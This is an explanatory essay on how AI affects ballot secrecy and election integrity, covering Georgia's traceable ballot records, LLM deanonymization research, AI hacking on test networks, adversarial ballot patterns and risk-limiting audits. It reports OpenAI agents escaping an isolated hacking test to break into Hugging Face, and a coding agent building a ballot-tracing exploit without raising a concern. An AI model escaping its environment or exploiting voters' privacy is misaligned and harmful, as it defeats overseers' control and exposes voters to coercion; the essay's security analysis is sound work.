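The secret ballot left a loophole because anyone could still see who turned up to vote. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser studied newspaper reports of election corruption in rural New York before and after the state adopted the secret ballot in the 1890s. Party workers mostly paid people to vote before the change, but afterward they more often paid their opponents' supporters to stay home.

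### The flaw in Georgia's scanners

Voters in Georgia make their choices on a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot, which they feed into a scanner. The scanner creates a cast-vote record, an electronic record of the choices on the ballot without the voter's name, and labels it with an ID number. A central computer then shuffles the records to hide the order in which people voted.

In October 2022, Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues disclosed in *DVSorder* that the ID numbers two models of Dominion Voting Systems scanner assigned to ballot records looked random but followed a predictable sequence. Anyone who had the shuffled records could put them back in the order in which people voted. The flaw could not change votes or affect a result.

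The order in which ballots were cast can identify voters only when combined with knowledge of who voted when. Many scanners display a running count of ballots, so a man who votes right after his wife could note the number and later find her ballot in the published records. In many states, party observers may also sit in the polling place and write down who votes.

Parts of 21 states used the scanners, and the researchers found that places in 11 of them had already published vulnerable records. The researchers told Dominion in August 2022. *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency declined to coordinate the disclosure and that Dominion's first notice to its customers did not mention the flaw. San Francisco went on publishing vulnerable records for months because California had not passed on the warning. Dominion's fix won federal certification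 in March 2023, but it was part of a major upgrade that was costly to install. Georgia, the only state to use the system statewide, postponed the upgrade until after the 2024 election and had still not installed it in 2026.

Delaying a fix was easier to defend when exploiting the flaw required a trained programmer. Georgia officials had mostly dismissed the problem as too convoluted for anyone to exploit (Groves, 2026, *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*).

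### How many ballots a $20 subscription could trace

Max Springer, who studies algorithms at Princeton University, is not a security researcher and had never been to Georgia. In the summer of 2026 he paid $20 for access to an AI coding agent, gave it the published research on the flaw, and asked whether the flaw could be exploited in Georgia's May primary. Springer reports in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that he had a working program within a couple of hours, and that the agent never refused or raised a concern. He used only public records. The table shows what he could establish at each stage.

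| Records used | Ballots or voters | What he could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot records | 1.52 million ballots in 114 counties | The order of 98.9% of the ballots cast in person there, without names |
| The same, plus the list of early voters | All the early in-person voters he analyzed | A certain match for about 1% |
| The same, plus check-in and scanner records | 650 early voters in Heard County | One specific ballot for most of them, and for the rest a choice between two neighboring ballots |
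| The same | 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, in Cherokee County | Much the same result |

The certain matches are people who were alone in some group, such as the only Democrat from a precinct to vote on a given day. The matches in Heard and Cherokee are less certain. Groves puts the number of people identified there "with fair certainty" at more than 2,200, about seven in eight of the early voters.

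A reader who commented on Springer's post objected that people do not scan their ballots in the order they check in. Some take longer to vote, and a person who checks in and leaves without scanning would shift every later match by one place. Lutz (2022) had pointed out in *The "DVSorder" Dominion Ballot Numbering Vulnerability*, when the flaw became public, that linking a ballot to a voter requires the exact order of scanning. Springer also couldn't check his matches without asking voters how they had voted. Gabriel Sterling, an official in the secretary of state's office, said there was still a fair amount of guessing.

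This objection is weaker in a primary than in a general election. Georgia's records show which party's ballot each primary voter took, so if the matching of voters to ballots slipped by one place, it would soon pair a Democratic voter with a Republican ballot, revealing the error. In November every voter in a precinct gets the same ballot, which removes most of those checks. But at a quiet polling place, with several minutes between voters, the ballots would usually be in the same order as the voters anyway, and by the formula above, a vote buyer doesn't need certainty.

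Jeanne Dufort, a voter with no technical training who chairs a county Democratic committee, also says she used AI and public records to match voters to their ballots. She says it took her a few hours to do this for primary ballots in one rural county. Her account comes from Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), a notice about a lawsuit in which she is a plaintiff, so she has an interest in showing that ballots can be traced. In both her case and Springer's, the attack was not new, but AI did the work of the programmer who would have been needed to turn a research paper into working software.

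### Georgia's response

In July 2026 the secretary of state's office told counties to remove some of the data Springer had used from records before releasing them. It later told them to send requests for the most sensitive files to the state, which would black out the ID numbers. Brumback (2026), in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, reports that the office was also working with a vendor to scramble the order of the records before publication.

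In August, Salleigh Grubbs, a Republican member of the State Election Board, proposed a rule to make the state install the software update before the midterms. The state's lawyer replied that the update lacked state certification, would take months to install, and had no funding from the legislature. Officials had put the cost of installing it at $15 million. The board rejected the rule, partly because some members doubted they had the authority to impose it.

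The Georgia Republican Party and the Republican National Committee then asked the board to have poll workers collect ballots and shuffle them before scanning. The board held an emergency meeting on 1 October, less than two weeks before early voting began. *Georgia Holds Emergency Election Meeting After a Researcher Used AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Ben Adida, founder of the nonprofit election-software maker VotingWorks, told the board that blacking out the ID numbers substantially addressed the flaw. Grubbs argued that the redactions broke Georgia's open-records law. Janelle King, another conservative member, objected to retraining every poll worker so late and asked, "How do I know that in the shuffling something doesn't fall out?" *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan* (Thanawala, 2026) reports that two Republican members criticized their own party's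 proposal. Georgia entered the midterms with the flawed scanners still in use and the records restricted.

Those restrictions keep the data from the public but not from the institutions that already hold it. Counties send cast-vote records to VotingWorks, which helps run the state's audit of the count. On 13 November, Dufort and two other activists sued to stop VotingWorks from accepting traceable files. VotingWorks says it removes an identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs say this often isn't enough. The 2024 research supports their general point. The order of the records in a file can reveal numbers even after someone deletes them, so the researchers also recommend reshuffling the records.

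Older ballots are exposed too, because the scanners have run the same software since Georgia bought them in 2019. In January 2026 the FBI seized more than 650 boxes of records from Fulton County's 2020 election, which President Trump has long claimed was fraudulent. In late November a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board unredacted copies. *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (Groves, 2026) reports that a protective order limits access to them and that the county appealed on grounds of ballot secrecy. There is no evidence that anyone in government has matched these ballots to voters. But the people with the easiest access to unredacted records work for governments and their contractors, and governments have the worst record of violating voters' insulation from pressure.

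### Guessing politics without a ballot

Someone without access to ballots can try to infer how people vote from what they say. This is easy for people who openly support a party, and harder for those who criticize a government under a pseudonym or never mention politics.

Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether AI could unmask the first group in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own professional profiles. After removing such direct clues, they gave an AI agent with web access the rest of each user's profile and comments and asked it to identify the person. It correctly named 67 percent of the users, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could investigate 10,000 anonymous critics for at most $40,000. In separate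 tests that matched accounts across databases, LLMs linked up to 68 percent of users, again with 90 percent of matches correct, while the best older method linked almost none.

The Hacker News users had once been willing to publish their names, so they were probably less guarded than a dissident would be. People who write little, or who keep their jobs and hometowns out of their posts, reveal less that could identify them. A precision of 90 percent also means that one accusation in ten is against the wrong person.

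In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that, given one Democrat and one Republican, a statistical model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time from the pages they had liked on Facebook. That took structured data on thousands of people and a model trained for the purpose. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that LLMs can infer political leanings from ordinary discussions on Reddit and a debating site, and do it better than traditional models. The guesses improved as the researchers combined more of a person's posts, and some useful clues were words that aren't political. Tastes, slang and political views tend to go together, so people can reveal their leanings without discussing politics.

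This adds less in the United States, because many states publish each voter's party registration or the party primary she voted in, and campaigns already buy this information. It would add more in a country where party membership is private and dangerous to admit.

### What a probable guess is good for

A vote buyer can't enforce a bargain by guessing from someone's posts how they voted. If he judges a woman's politics by what she wrote last year, his judgment will be the same whichever way she votes on Tuesday. She gains nothing by complying, so the bribe fails just as it does under a secret ballot. Tracing real ballots, even imperfectly, therefore creates a much greater risk of vote buying than inferring people's views.

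Software's guesses about how people vote can also lead to discrimination. An employer choosing between two equally good applicants could reject the one the software marks as a political opponent, and would lose almost nothing if the guess was wrong. An official with discretion over permits or benefits could do the same, with as little to lose. Neither would have to explain the decision, and the applicant would never learn the reason.

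A party could use software's guesses about how people vote to revive the New York method of keeping opponents at home. Suppose the software is right about 80 percent of the people it lists as opponents. If threats or payments keep 50 people on the list from voting, the other side loses 40 votes and the party loses 10 of its own, for a net gain of 30. The secret ballot offers no protection here, because the party only needs to check that these people stayed home, and in most American states public records show who voted, though not how.

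Governments that rule by fear can tolerate the most error, since even wrong accusations make people more careful. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. Foreign students can't vote, so this did not violate voters' insulation from pressure, but it shows a government planning to act against individuals based on an AI's reading of their posts.

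Large-scale vote buying still happens without AI. Before Moldova's 2024 presidential election and referendum on joining the European Union, police said that a network tied to the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had sent about $15 million to more than 130,000 people in one month. An LLM could take over some of the work of local vote brokers by recruiting and instructing thousands of people in their own language, but it could not easily replace a broker who lives next door and notices who went to vote. Nobody seems to have documented a vote-buying operation that uses LLMs in this way.

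Sterling thinks people exaggerate the danger in Georgia, and argues that anyone who wanted to buy or force votes would find it easier to use mail ballots. A husband can stand over his wife while she fills one in, but he has to be there, and she knows he has seen it. Someone who traces ballots through records can find out how a stranger voted months later, without the voter knowing.

### Repairing the scanners and hiding small groups

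The obvious fix is the certified software update, which several states, including Michigan, have installed. Georgia could do the same before 2028 if the legislature funds it. Crimmins and colleagues were cautious about the update in 2024 because Dominion had not explained the new method and they had found no records made with it to test. The new manual still instructed officials to delete the ID numbers before sharing files, which seems unnecessary if the numbers are safe. The update also can't protect records that are already public.

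David Jefferson, commenting on Springer's post, proposed a method that would need no random numbers. The scanner would file each ballot according to the votes on it, grouping identical ballots together. The same ballots would then produce the same file whatever order they were cast in, so no software could recover the order from it. The ID numbers would also have to be removed, because in Georgia those numbers, rather than the order of the published file, revealed the sequence. Officials could sort the published copy themselves at the next election, but the scanner's memory is harder to fix because Dominion's scanners store ballots there in the order they arrive.

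Some places avoid the problem by scanning ballots at a central office instead of at the polling place. In San Diego County, voters drop their ballots into a sealed container, and the ballots are thoroughly mixed by the time staff scan them. Marilyn Marks, who runs the Coalition for Good Governance, proposed something similar for Georgia as a stopgap. The method is proven, but it requires seals and witnesses while the unscanned ballots are transported.

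None of these repairs protects a voter who is alone in her group. If a county reports one Republican ballot from a precinct on a given day, the list of voters shows whose it was. Officials can merge small groups before they publish, but merging a few people isn't always enough, because a group that votes unanimously has no secrets either. If a share *q* of local voters supports the leading candidate, and people choose independently, the chance that a group of *k* voters is unanimous is

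$$q^k + (1-q)^k$$

In a county that votes 80 percent one way, the chance that a group votes unanimously is about 52 percent for three voters, 11 percent for ten, and 0.1 percent for thirty. A minimum group size of ten would therefore expose the votes of about one group in nine there. A better rule would also check whether the group is unanimous.

### Public records against private votes

Publishing cast-vote records lets people who distrust an official total add up the votes themselves, as many Americans wanted to do after 2020. Crimmins and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their discovery was no reason to reduce transparency, because officials could clean the records and keep publishing them. Marks also objects to withholding records, because insiders and vendors would still have the sensitive information, but she wants the state to stop recording that information altogether.

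*The Still Secret Ballot*, by Shiro Kuriwaki, Jeffrey Lewis and Michael Morse, estimates how many voters' choices would be revealed by publishing every ballot record from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona. The ordinary precinct totals already revealed the choices of about 0.05 percent of voters, or roughly 1,000 people. Publishing the records would have raised this to 0.17 percent, or roughly 3,500 people. Most of these voters had cast unusual kinds of ballot, which officials could have grouped together. These figures assume that the records do not reveal the order in which people voted, an assumption that failed in Georgia.

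Complete records carry another risk that cleaning can't remove. Crimmins and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a voter can make her ballot identifiable by voting in a prearranged pattern in minor races. A ballot with 15 two-candidate races allows 32,768 patterns, enough to give every bribed voter in a town a different one. A vote buyer can then look for each pattern in the published file. Publishing each race separately would prevent this, but it would also stop outsiders from comparing a whole ballot with its scanned image.

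Publishing full ballot records has less benefit than it seems. The same paper points out that electronic records are of limited use in detecting electronic tampering, since whoever altered the count could alter them too. The result has to be checked against the paper ballots. Risk-limiting audits, which belong to the next link, do this by hand-checking randomly drawn ballots. A sensible compromise is to publish cleaned records with small groups merged, keep the originals under a court's control, and use the paper ballots to settle disputes. A Minnesota law goes partway by letting officials withhold ballot records likely to connect votes with voters.

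### Laws against intimidation

Revealing how someone voted is a felony in Georgia. Sara Tindall Ghazal, the board's only Democrat, thinks the penalty should deter people from using the flaw. It probably would deter a campaign from publishing a list of how people voted. But an employer or a sheriff could act on what they learned without telling anyone, as the Coalition for Good Governance points out, and the voter would have no evidence to take to court.

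Open threats are easier to punish. In 2020 the political operatives Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to thousands of voters, many of them Black, claiming that voting by mail would put their details into databases used by police and debt collectors. A federal judge held them liable in 2023 under the Voting Rights Act and other laws, and in 2024 they agreed to pay up to $1.25 million. The same laws would cover a call in an AI voice or a threat written by an LLM. But the penalty came long after the vote, as it did with the New Hampshire robocall.

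Lawmakers could address less visible abuses by making it a crime to compile a list that matches voters to their ballots, even if nobody reveals or uses it. Prosecutors would then only have to find the list, rather than prove why someone lost a job. Such a law would need an exception for researchers like Springer who test the system and report what they find.

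## Counting the ballots

A voter who has marked her ballot in secret still relies on other people and their machines to count it. The sixth link, integrity, covers first that count and then the rules that turn votes into seats.

AI threatens the count mainly through hacking. By December 2026 the strongest models could take over a test network that resembled a well-protected company's, and many election offices have weaker protection. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to change a vote total. The best defense is paper ballots that people can recount. They protect even against attacks nobody noticed, but only if someone checks them.

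### From the voter roll to the certified result

A vote depends on a series of systems run by different people. In *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), the Arizona Secretary of State's Office describes dozens of connected platforms in that state alone, some built decades apart. Thirteen of Arizona's 15 counties use the statewide registration database directly, and the other two keep their own systems but exchange records with it. The table shows the stages common to most American states.

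| Stage | What happens | Online? | Fallback if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration database | Determines who may vote, where, and often on which ballot | Yes | Backups, paper lists of voters, provisional ballots |
| Ballot preparation | Software lays out the ballot and tells scanners which oval belongs to whom; a printer produces it | The software should be offline; printing firms usually are not | Test ballots run before the election |
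| Scanner | Reads the marks and adds them up | Should be offline, but some machines contain modems | The paper ballots |
| Tally | A county computer combines the scanners' totals | Should be offline | Totals printed by each scanner |
| Results site | Publishes unofficial results on election night | Yes | The official count, which doesn't use the site |
| Certification | Officials reconcile the numbers, correct errors and sign the result | Mostly people and paper | Audits, recounts and courts |

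A hacker who altered the results website could cause confusion on election night, but the official totals would stay the same. Altering the registration database would do more harm, since voters might be missing from the roll or assigned to the wrong polling place.

The offline stages are not always as isolated as they should be. *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems, which found that intruders can often reach those systems from an office's ordinary network.

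In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence hired a small security firm, Mojave Research, to examine a Dominion voting system from Puerto Rico's 2024 election. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026) reports that the firm found at least a dozen serious software flaws, firewalls switched off, and active cellular modems that opened further ways into supposedly isolated software. The researchers exploited five of the flaws, all of which were already known and had fixes available. The firm found no evidence that anyone had used the weaknesses or altered votes. It examined only one system from one manufacturer, so its findings don't show how common such faults are.

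### What AI models can do to a network

Finding an unknown software flaw and turning it into a working break-in used to take rare skill. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do this better than all but the most skilled human hackers, and decided not to release it to the public. Instead, according to *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* (Whelan, 2026), the company gave about fifty organizations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair software first.

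The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by having a model attack a simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise the institute's small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that those two OpenAI models compromised the institute's most difficult network without human help in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

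The models had some advantages. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. An ordinary customer would run into the safeguards, and a bank would have staff watching for intruders. But the Arizona office notes that small counties often lack their own security staff and depend on help from the state, the region or federal agencies, so an intruder in a rural county's network might well face no defenders, as the models did.

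In van Ham and Lindberg's model of manipulation, this is a sharp fall in the direct cost of an attack. But to change the count, an attacker who had broken into a county's network would still have to get from the office computers to the scanners or the tally, and then hope that nobody compared the totals with the paper ballots.

An AI system might also damage an election system without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whelan argues that an AI system pursuing an unrelated goal could do the same to an election system that happened to be in its path. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it happening to an election system.

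Experts describe the change differently. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026), written soon after the Mythos announcement, calls it a difference of degree, because human researchers could have found the same flaws and officials have long prepared for attacks by hostile governments. Discussing Georgia's ballot-tracing flaw, J. Alex Halderman, a voting-technology specialist at the University of Michigan, told Brumback that flaws are much easier to exploit "now that AI can do all of the technical work for you", as it did in that case.

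Defenses built against Russian military hackers are still useful now that amateurs can try similar attacks. But a small county that no foreign government would have bothered with might now be a target for someone with a grudge and $168 to spend. The Brennan Center made its argument before the December tests, which make it harder to believe that election offices can keep every intruder out. Its stronger point is that officials can recover from an attack, because they plan for their technology to fail and keep the means to count without it.

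### Attacks on election systems in 2025 and 2026

Recorded attacks have so far done little damage to elections. In June 2025, attackers broke into Arizona's online portal for candidates and replaced the candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. Arizona officials believe the attackers had ties to Iran. The state says they did not compromise voter registrations or election results. That September, during Moldova's parliamentary election, attackers used thousands of hijacked home routers to direct more than 16 million attack sessions at the country's central election systems. According to SC Media, the attack failed.

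During the American midterms in November 2026, a surge of traffic that the secretary of state described as a cyberattack temporarily knocked Washington State's online map of ballot drop boxes offline (KIRO 7, *WA midterm election 2026*, 2026). By 9:30 on election night, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation (DiMolfetta, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, 2026). A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place, but *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the threats that day as limited overall.

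Registration databases have a worse record. In its September 2026 plan, CISA wrote that hackers had tried to breach them in all 50 states and had succeeded in at least 20 over the past decade. The Brennan Center's *Voter Registration Database Protections Are Resilient* (2026) finds no evidence that anyone corrupted these systems in any earlier election. Both can be true if the intruders read or copied records without changing them. Copied records are less valuable than they may seem, because campaigns can already buy much of the same information. But an intruder who can read a database may be close to being able to edit it, so the breaches are still worrying.

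No public evidence shows that AI carried out any of these attacks, and flooding a website with traffic doesn't require AI. But an AI-written email that tricks a clerk into giving up her password would be hard to tell from a good human one, so such attacks could have gone unrecognized. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the two agencies warned election officials, campaigns and voters that criminals could commit this kind of fraud. Tests have shown that AI can break into comparable networks, but the case that it could attack an election system still rests on argument because no such attack has been observed.

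### AI for defenders, and the problem of patches

Defenders can search their own systems with the same models. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* that experts had used AI to find a bug in a logistics system belonging to an independent agency that provides election information. But election offices have had little access to the best tools. Whelan points out that Anthropic invited no election authority or voting-machine company into Project Glasswing. Anthropic has not explained why, and Whelan guesses the reason is that elections bring it few customers and little revenue.

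Finding more flaws only helps if someone fixes them. In Puerto Rico, nobody had installed the fixes that were already available. Most American states require voting systems to be certified before use, and a software update can require recertification, which discourages officials from making changes before an election. Mojave's chief technology officer, Manbir Gulati, said that Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business, had told Mojave it planned no changes before November 2026. Liberty said it had never received Mojave's report.

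This delay mattered less when people found new flaws once every few years. If AI finds them every week, an office that needs months to install each repair will fall further behind. CISA has urged officials to let security updates be installed immediately without affecting a system's certification. Some testing would still be necessary because a rushed update can break a scanner, but regulators could test a small security fix much faster than a new voting system.

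### The decline of CISA

For several years, Washington helped local election offices that couldn't protect themselves. The federal government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, and from 2018 CISA gave states free vulnerability scans, threat intelligence, security inspections and help during attacks. It also funded a center, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, through which election offices warned one another about threats. The nonprofit's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* reported more than 1,000 participants on Election Day and no successful compromise of election systems.

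President Trump's second administration cut most of this in 2025. CISA lost about a third of its workforce, according to States United's *Sharing the Facts About the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*, and ended its funding for the warning service. ProPublica reported that the agency eventually fired or transferred every employee who specialized in elections. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CISA, told ProPublica that the agency had strayed from its legal mission and had been "electioneering instead of defending America's critical infrastructure".

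*Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) reports that early in the same term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it, and report its findings for the White House. CISA normally tells manufacturers about the flaws it finds, but this time it was ordered not to. The account comes from two unnamed former officials, one of whom feared that the White House would save the findings to invalidate election results it didn't like. Staff repeatedly answered that the task was impossible, partly because the people able to do it had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually gave up.

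Mojave's report shows that hacking a voting machine to find its weaknesses is useful. But doing it in secret and keeping the flaws from the manufacturer leaves every county that uses the machine exposed, and whoever holds the findings can exploit them or use them to cast doubt on an honest result. The request also makes it harder to revive CISA's old role, because an election office that admits a weakness to a federal agency has to trust the agency to help fix it.

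The administration restored some help shortly before the midterms. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, announced in July 2026 that CISA's services would be available again, and the agency published its security plan on 24 September. In *40 days to midterms* (2026), election officials told ABC News that this was too late. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that CISA would be largely absent on Election Day, though it had run a war room for state and local officials in 2024.

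States have replaced only part of the federal support they lost. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes officials caught between federal directives they don't trust and the risk of a criminal investigation. Arizona contained the attack on its candidate portal with help from its National Guard and its own department of homeland security. But in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75 percent of local election officials said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts. Arizona's legislature has not funded most of what the secretary of state's office requested, and a single contractor supports some of its critical systems.

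CISA's help probably made break-ins less likely, but a single administration could withdraw it. States could protect themselves better by paying jointly for a service that no single government can switch off. Until they do, they should assume some attacks will succeed, which makes it more important to be able to detect a false count.

### Ballots that fool a machine reader

An attacker might be able to make a scanner miscount votes without breaking into it, by altering what it scans. Scanners have traditionally detected whether a voter filled in an oval by how dark it is. Researchers have proposed replacing this method with machine learning models, which are trained on thousands of example images and can also recognize check marks, crosses and scribbles. But such models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too faint for people to notice that cause the model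 to misread them.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, asked how many ballots an attacker would have to alter to change a result. Their hypothetical attacker knows how the ballot-reading model works and controls a ballot printer. Before the ballots reach voters, he adds a faint pattern to the blank oval beside his candidate's name so that the model classifies it as marked.

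What happens next depends on the voter. If she chooses his candidate, her pen covers the pattern and nothing changes. If she skips the race, the model records a vote for his candidate. If she chooses the rival, the model sees two marks, and in the study's main scenario officials discard the vote. Each altered ballot therefore costs the rival one vote of her lead when the voter chose her or skipped the race. The share of ballots that brings the race to a tie is

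$$p_c = \frac{\Delta}{1 + \Delta - p_b}$$

where *p_b* is the rival's true share of all ballots and *Δ* is her lead over the attacker's candidate. Suppose she has 50 percent, he has 48 percent, and 2 percent of voters skip the race. The attacker then needs 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8 percent of all ballots. In an election with a million voters, that is about 38,500.

Kamal and colleagues also derive the share of ballots an attacker would have to alter for a given chance of winning, rather than just a tie. For a 95 percent chance, the attacker in this example would need to alter about 4.2 percent of ballots among a million voters and 6.9 percent among 10,000, because random variation matters more in a small electorate. The smaller race would still take only about 690 altered ballots, which a single print shop could produce.

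The formula assumes that every altered ballot fools the model, so the researchers tested this assumption with printed images. They trained four models and took 1,000 images of ovals for each, half blank and half filled. Applying six kinds of pattern at six strengths gave 144,000 images, which they printed on an office laser printer and scanned. A panel of six election security experts helped them choose strengths that people would not notice. The table shows how often each model read the ovals correctly at those strengths, under the pattern that worked best against it.

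| Model | Unaltered prints | Altered images, not printed | Altered images, printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, a simple linear model | 97.7% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16, an image-recognition network | 97.2% | 0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20, another such network | 97.6% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT, a newer and much larger model | 99.4% | 49.8% | 50.1% |

ResNet-20 failed completely on the digital versions, but printing and scanning removed almost all of the attack's effect on it. CaiT did worst on the printed ballots, so a bigger model is not necessarily a safer one. Its score of about 50 percent doesn't mean it was guessing, because models commonly misread all the altered ovals of one kind, such as the blank ones, and read the other kind correctly. If only half of the altered ballots fooled the model, the attacker would need twice as many, or 7.7 percent in the example.

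The researchers did not attack any system that American elections use. Their test shows that the danger would be real if officials adopted machine-learning ballot readers without protecting them. The attack would leave clues. In the example, about 1.9 percent of all ballots would appear to contain two votes in the same race, far more than usual. Many polling-place scanners warn voters about double votes, and a voter who knew she had marked one oval would probably complain, but people who vote by mail get no such warning.

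Something like this happened by accident in Windham, New Hampshire, in 2020, when a machine folded absentee ballots so that the crease ran through the oval of a Democratic candidate for the state legislature. Scanners read some of the creases as votes. People who had chosen four Republicans for the four seats then seemed to have chosen five candidates, so their votes in that race did not count. A hand recount gave each Republican about 300 more votes, but investigators did not work out the cause until months later.

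### How a risk-limiting audit works

The recount in Windham happened because a losing candidate asked for it. A better system would check every important result without waiting for suspicion, since a competent attacker would avoid raising any. In 2006, the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a standard called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots make this possible, but somebody has to compare them with the reported result.

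Recounting every ballot by hand is slow and expensive. A risk-limiting audit instead checks a random sample and draws more ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or auditors have counted every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5 percent, if the reported winner lost, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. That figure applies only when the reported result is wrong, so it isn't the probability that an announced winner is the right one.

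The simpler method, ballot polling, resembles an opinion poll of the paper. Suppose the reported winner leads by 51 percent to 49. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.02 for each sampled ballot that favors the reported winner and by 0.98 for each that favors the loser, and stop once the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. The score climbs slowly because nearly half of the ballots push it down. Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates derived the expected sample in *BRAVO* (2012). For a close race between two candidates, it is roughly

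$$n \approx \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}$$

Here *α* is the risk limit and *m* is the winner's lead as a share of ballots cast. With a risk limit of 5 percent and a lead of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 2 × 3.0/0.0004, or about 15,000 ballots.

A ballot-comparison audit needs far fewer because it checks the computer's work one ballot at a time. Auditors draw a paper ballot, find its cast-vote record, and see whether the two agree. One wrong record can shift the lead by at most two votes, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner. To produce a false lead of 2 points, then, at least 1 percent of the records must be wrong. The chance of drawing 299 ballots and missing all of those errors is 0.99 to the power of 299, which is just under 5 percent. The rule that Lindeman and Stark explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) adds a small allowance for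 honest mistakes:

$$n \approx \frac{2\gamma\ln(1/\alpha)}{m}$$

With their usual value for the allowance, *γ* = 1.039, an audit that finds no errors can stop after about 310 ballots. Only the first formula squares the lead, so the difference between the two methods grows quickly as races get closer.

| Reported lead | Ballot polling, expected sample | Ballot comparison, no errors found |
|---|---|---|
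| 10 points | 600 | 60 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 125 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 310 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.5 points | 240,000 | 1,250 |

These sample sizes barely depend on how many people voted. Fifteen thousand ballots are less than 1 percent of the vote in a state with two million voters, but in a county race with 20,000 ballots and the same narrow lead, officials might as well count every ballot by hand. Georgia used ballot polling in 2020, when Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a point. The sample would have needed nearly a million ballots, so officials counted all five million by hand, which confirmed that he had won.

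### Why it catches an attack nobody noticed

Suppose the attacker with the printer alters 5 percent of the ballots, every altered ballot fools the ballot reader, and nobody notices the patterns. His candidate, who really lost by 2 points, now appears to have won by 0.6 points. For a lead that small, a ballot-comparison audit starts with about 1,040 ballots. On roughly 27 of them, the auditors will see one vote where the computer recorded two, or an empty race where it recorded a vote.

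Each of these errors pushes the stopping point back by about 230 ballots, so 27 of them add more than 6,000. The larger sample then contains more errors, and the audit can't finish until people have counted every ballot by hand. They would count the voters' pen marks and find that the other candidate had won, without needing to know anything about AI, printers or patterns.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that had tampered with a scanner or the tally computer. However well it hid its traces, it could not change the ink on ballots in a sealed box. AI attacks on elections may grow far more sophisticated without making the audit less reliable.

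No risk-limiting audit has yet detected hacking in a public election, but hand counts have corrected serious machine errors. In 2019, new voting machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, credited Abe Kassis, a candidate for judge, with 164 of about 55,000 votes. Officials counted the machines' paper records overnight and found that he had won by about 1,000 votes. The machine total was so implausible that anyone would have checked it, but an attacker would choose a more believable number, so auditors should draw ballots at random and not from a list of suspicious places.

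### Where the audit fails

An audit can't check votes that left no paper record. A quarter of American votes went through paperless systems in 2016, but the Brennan Center reports that nearly every vote now has a paper record. Louisiana voters still used paperless machines at the polls in 2024. Brazil votes entirely on paperless machines. Each machine prints its totals when the polls close, so parties can check that the national sum is right, but nobody can check whether the machine recorded each vote correctly.

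Paper ballots can also be wrong. Where a touchscreen prints the ballot, as in Georgia, hacked software could print a candidate the voter didn't pick. To test whether people would notice, Halderman and his colleagues ran a mock election in which the machines changed one choice on every printout. Only about 7 percent of the voters told a poll worker. An audit would miss the change because it checks the count against the altered ballots. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem, and poll workers can reduce it by asking voters to check their printouts.

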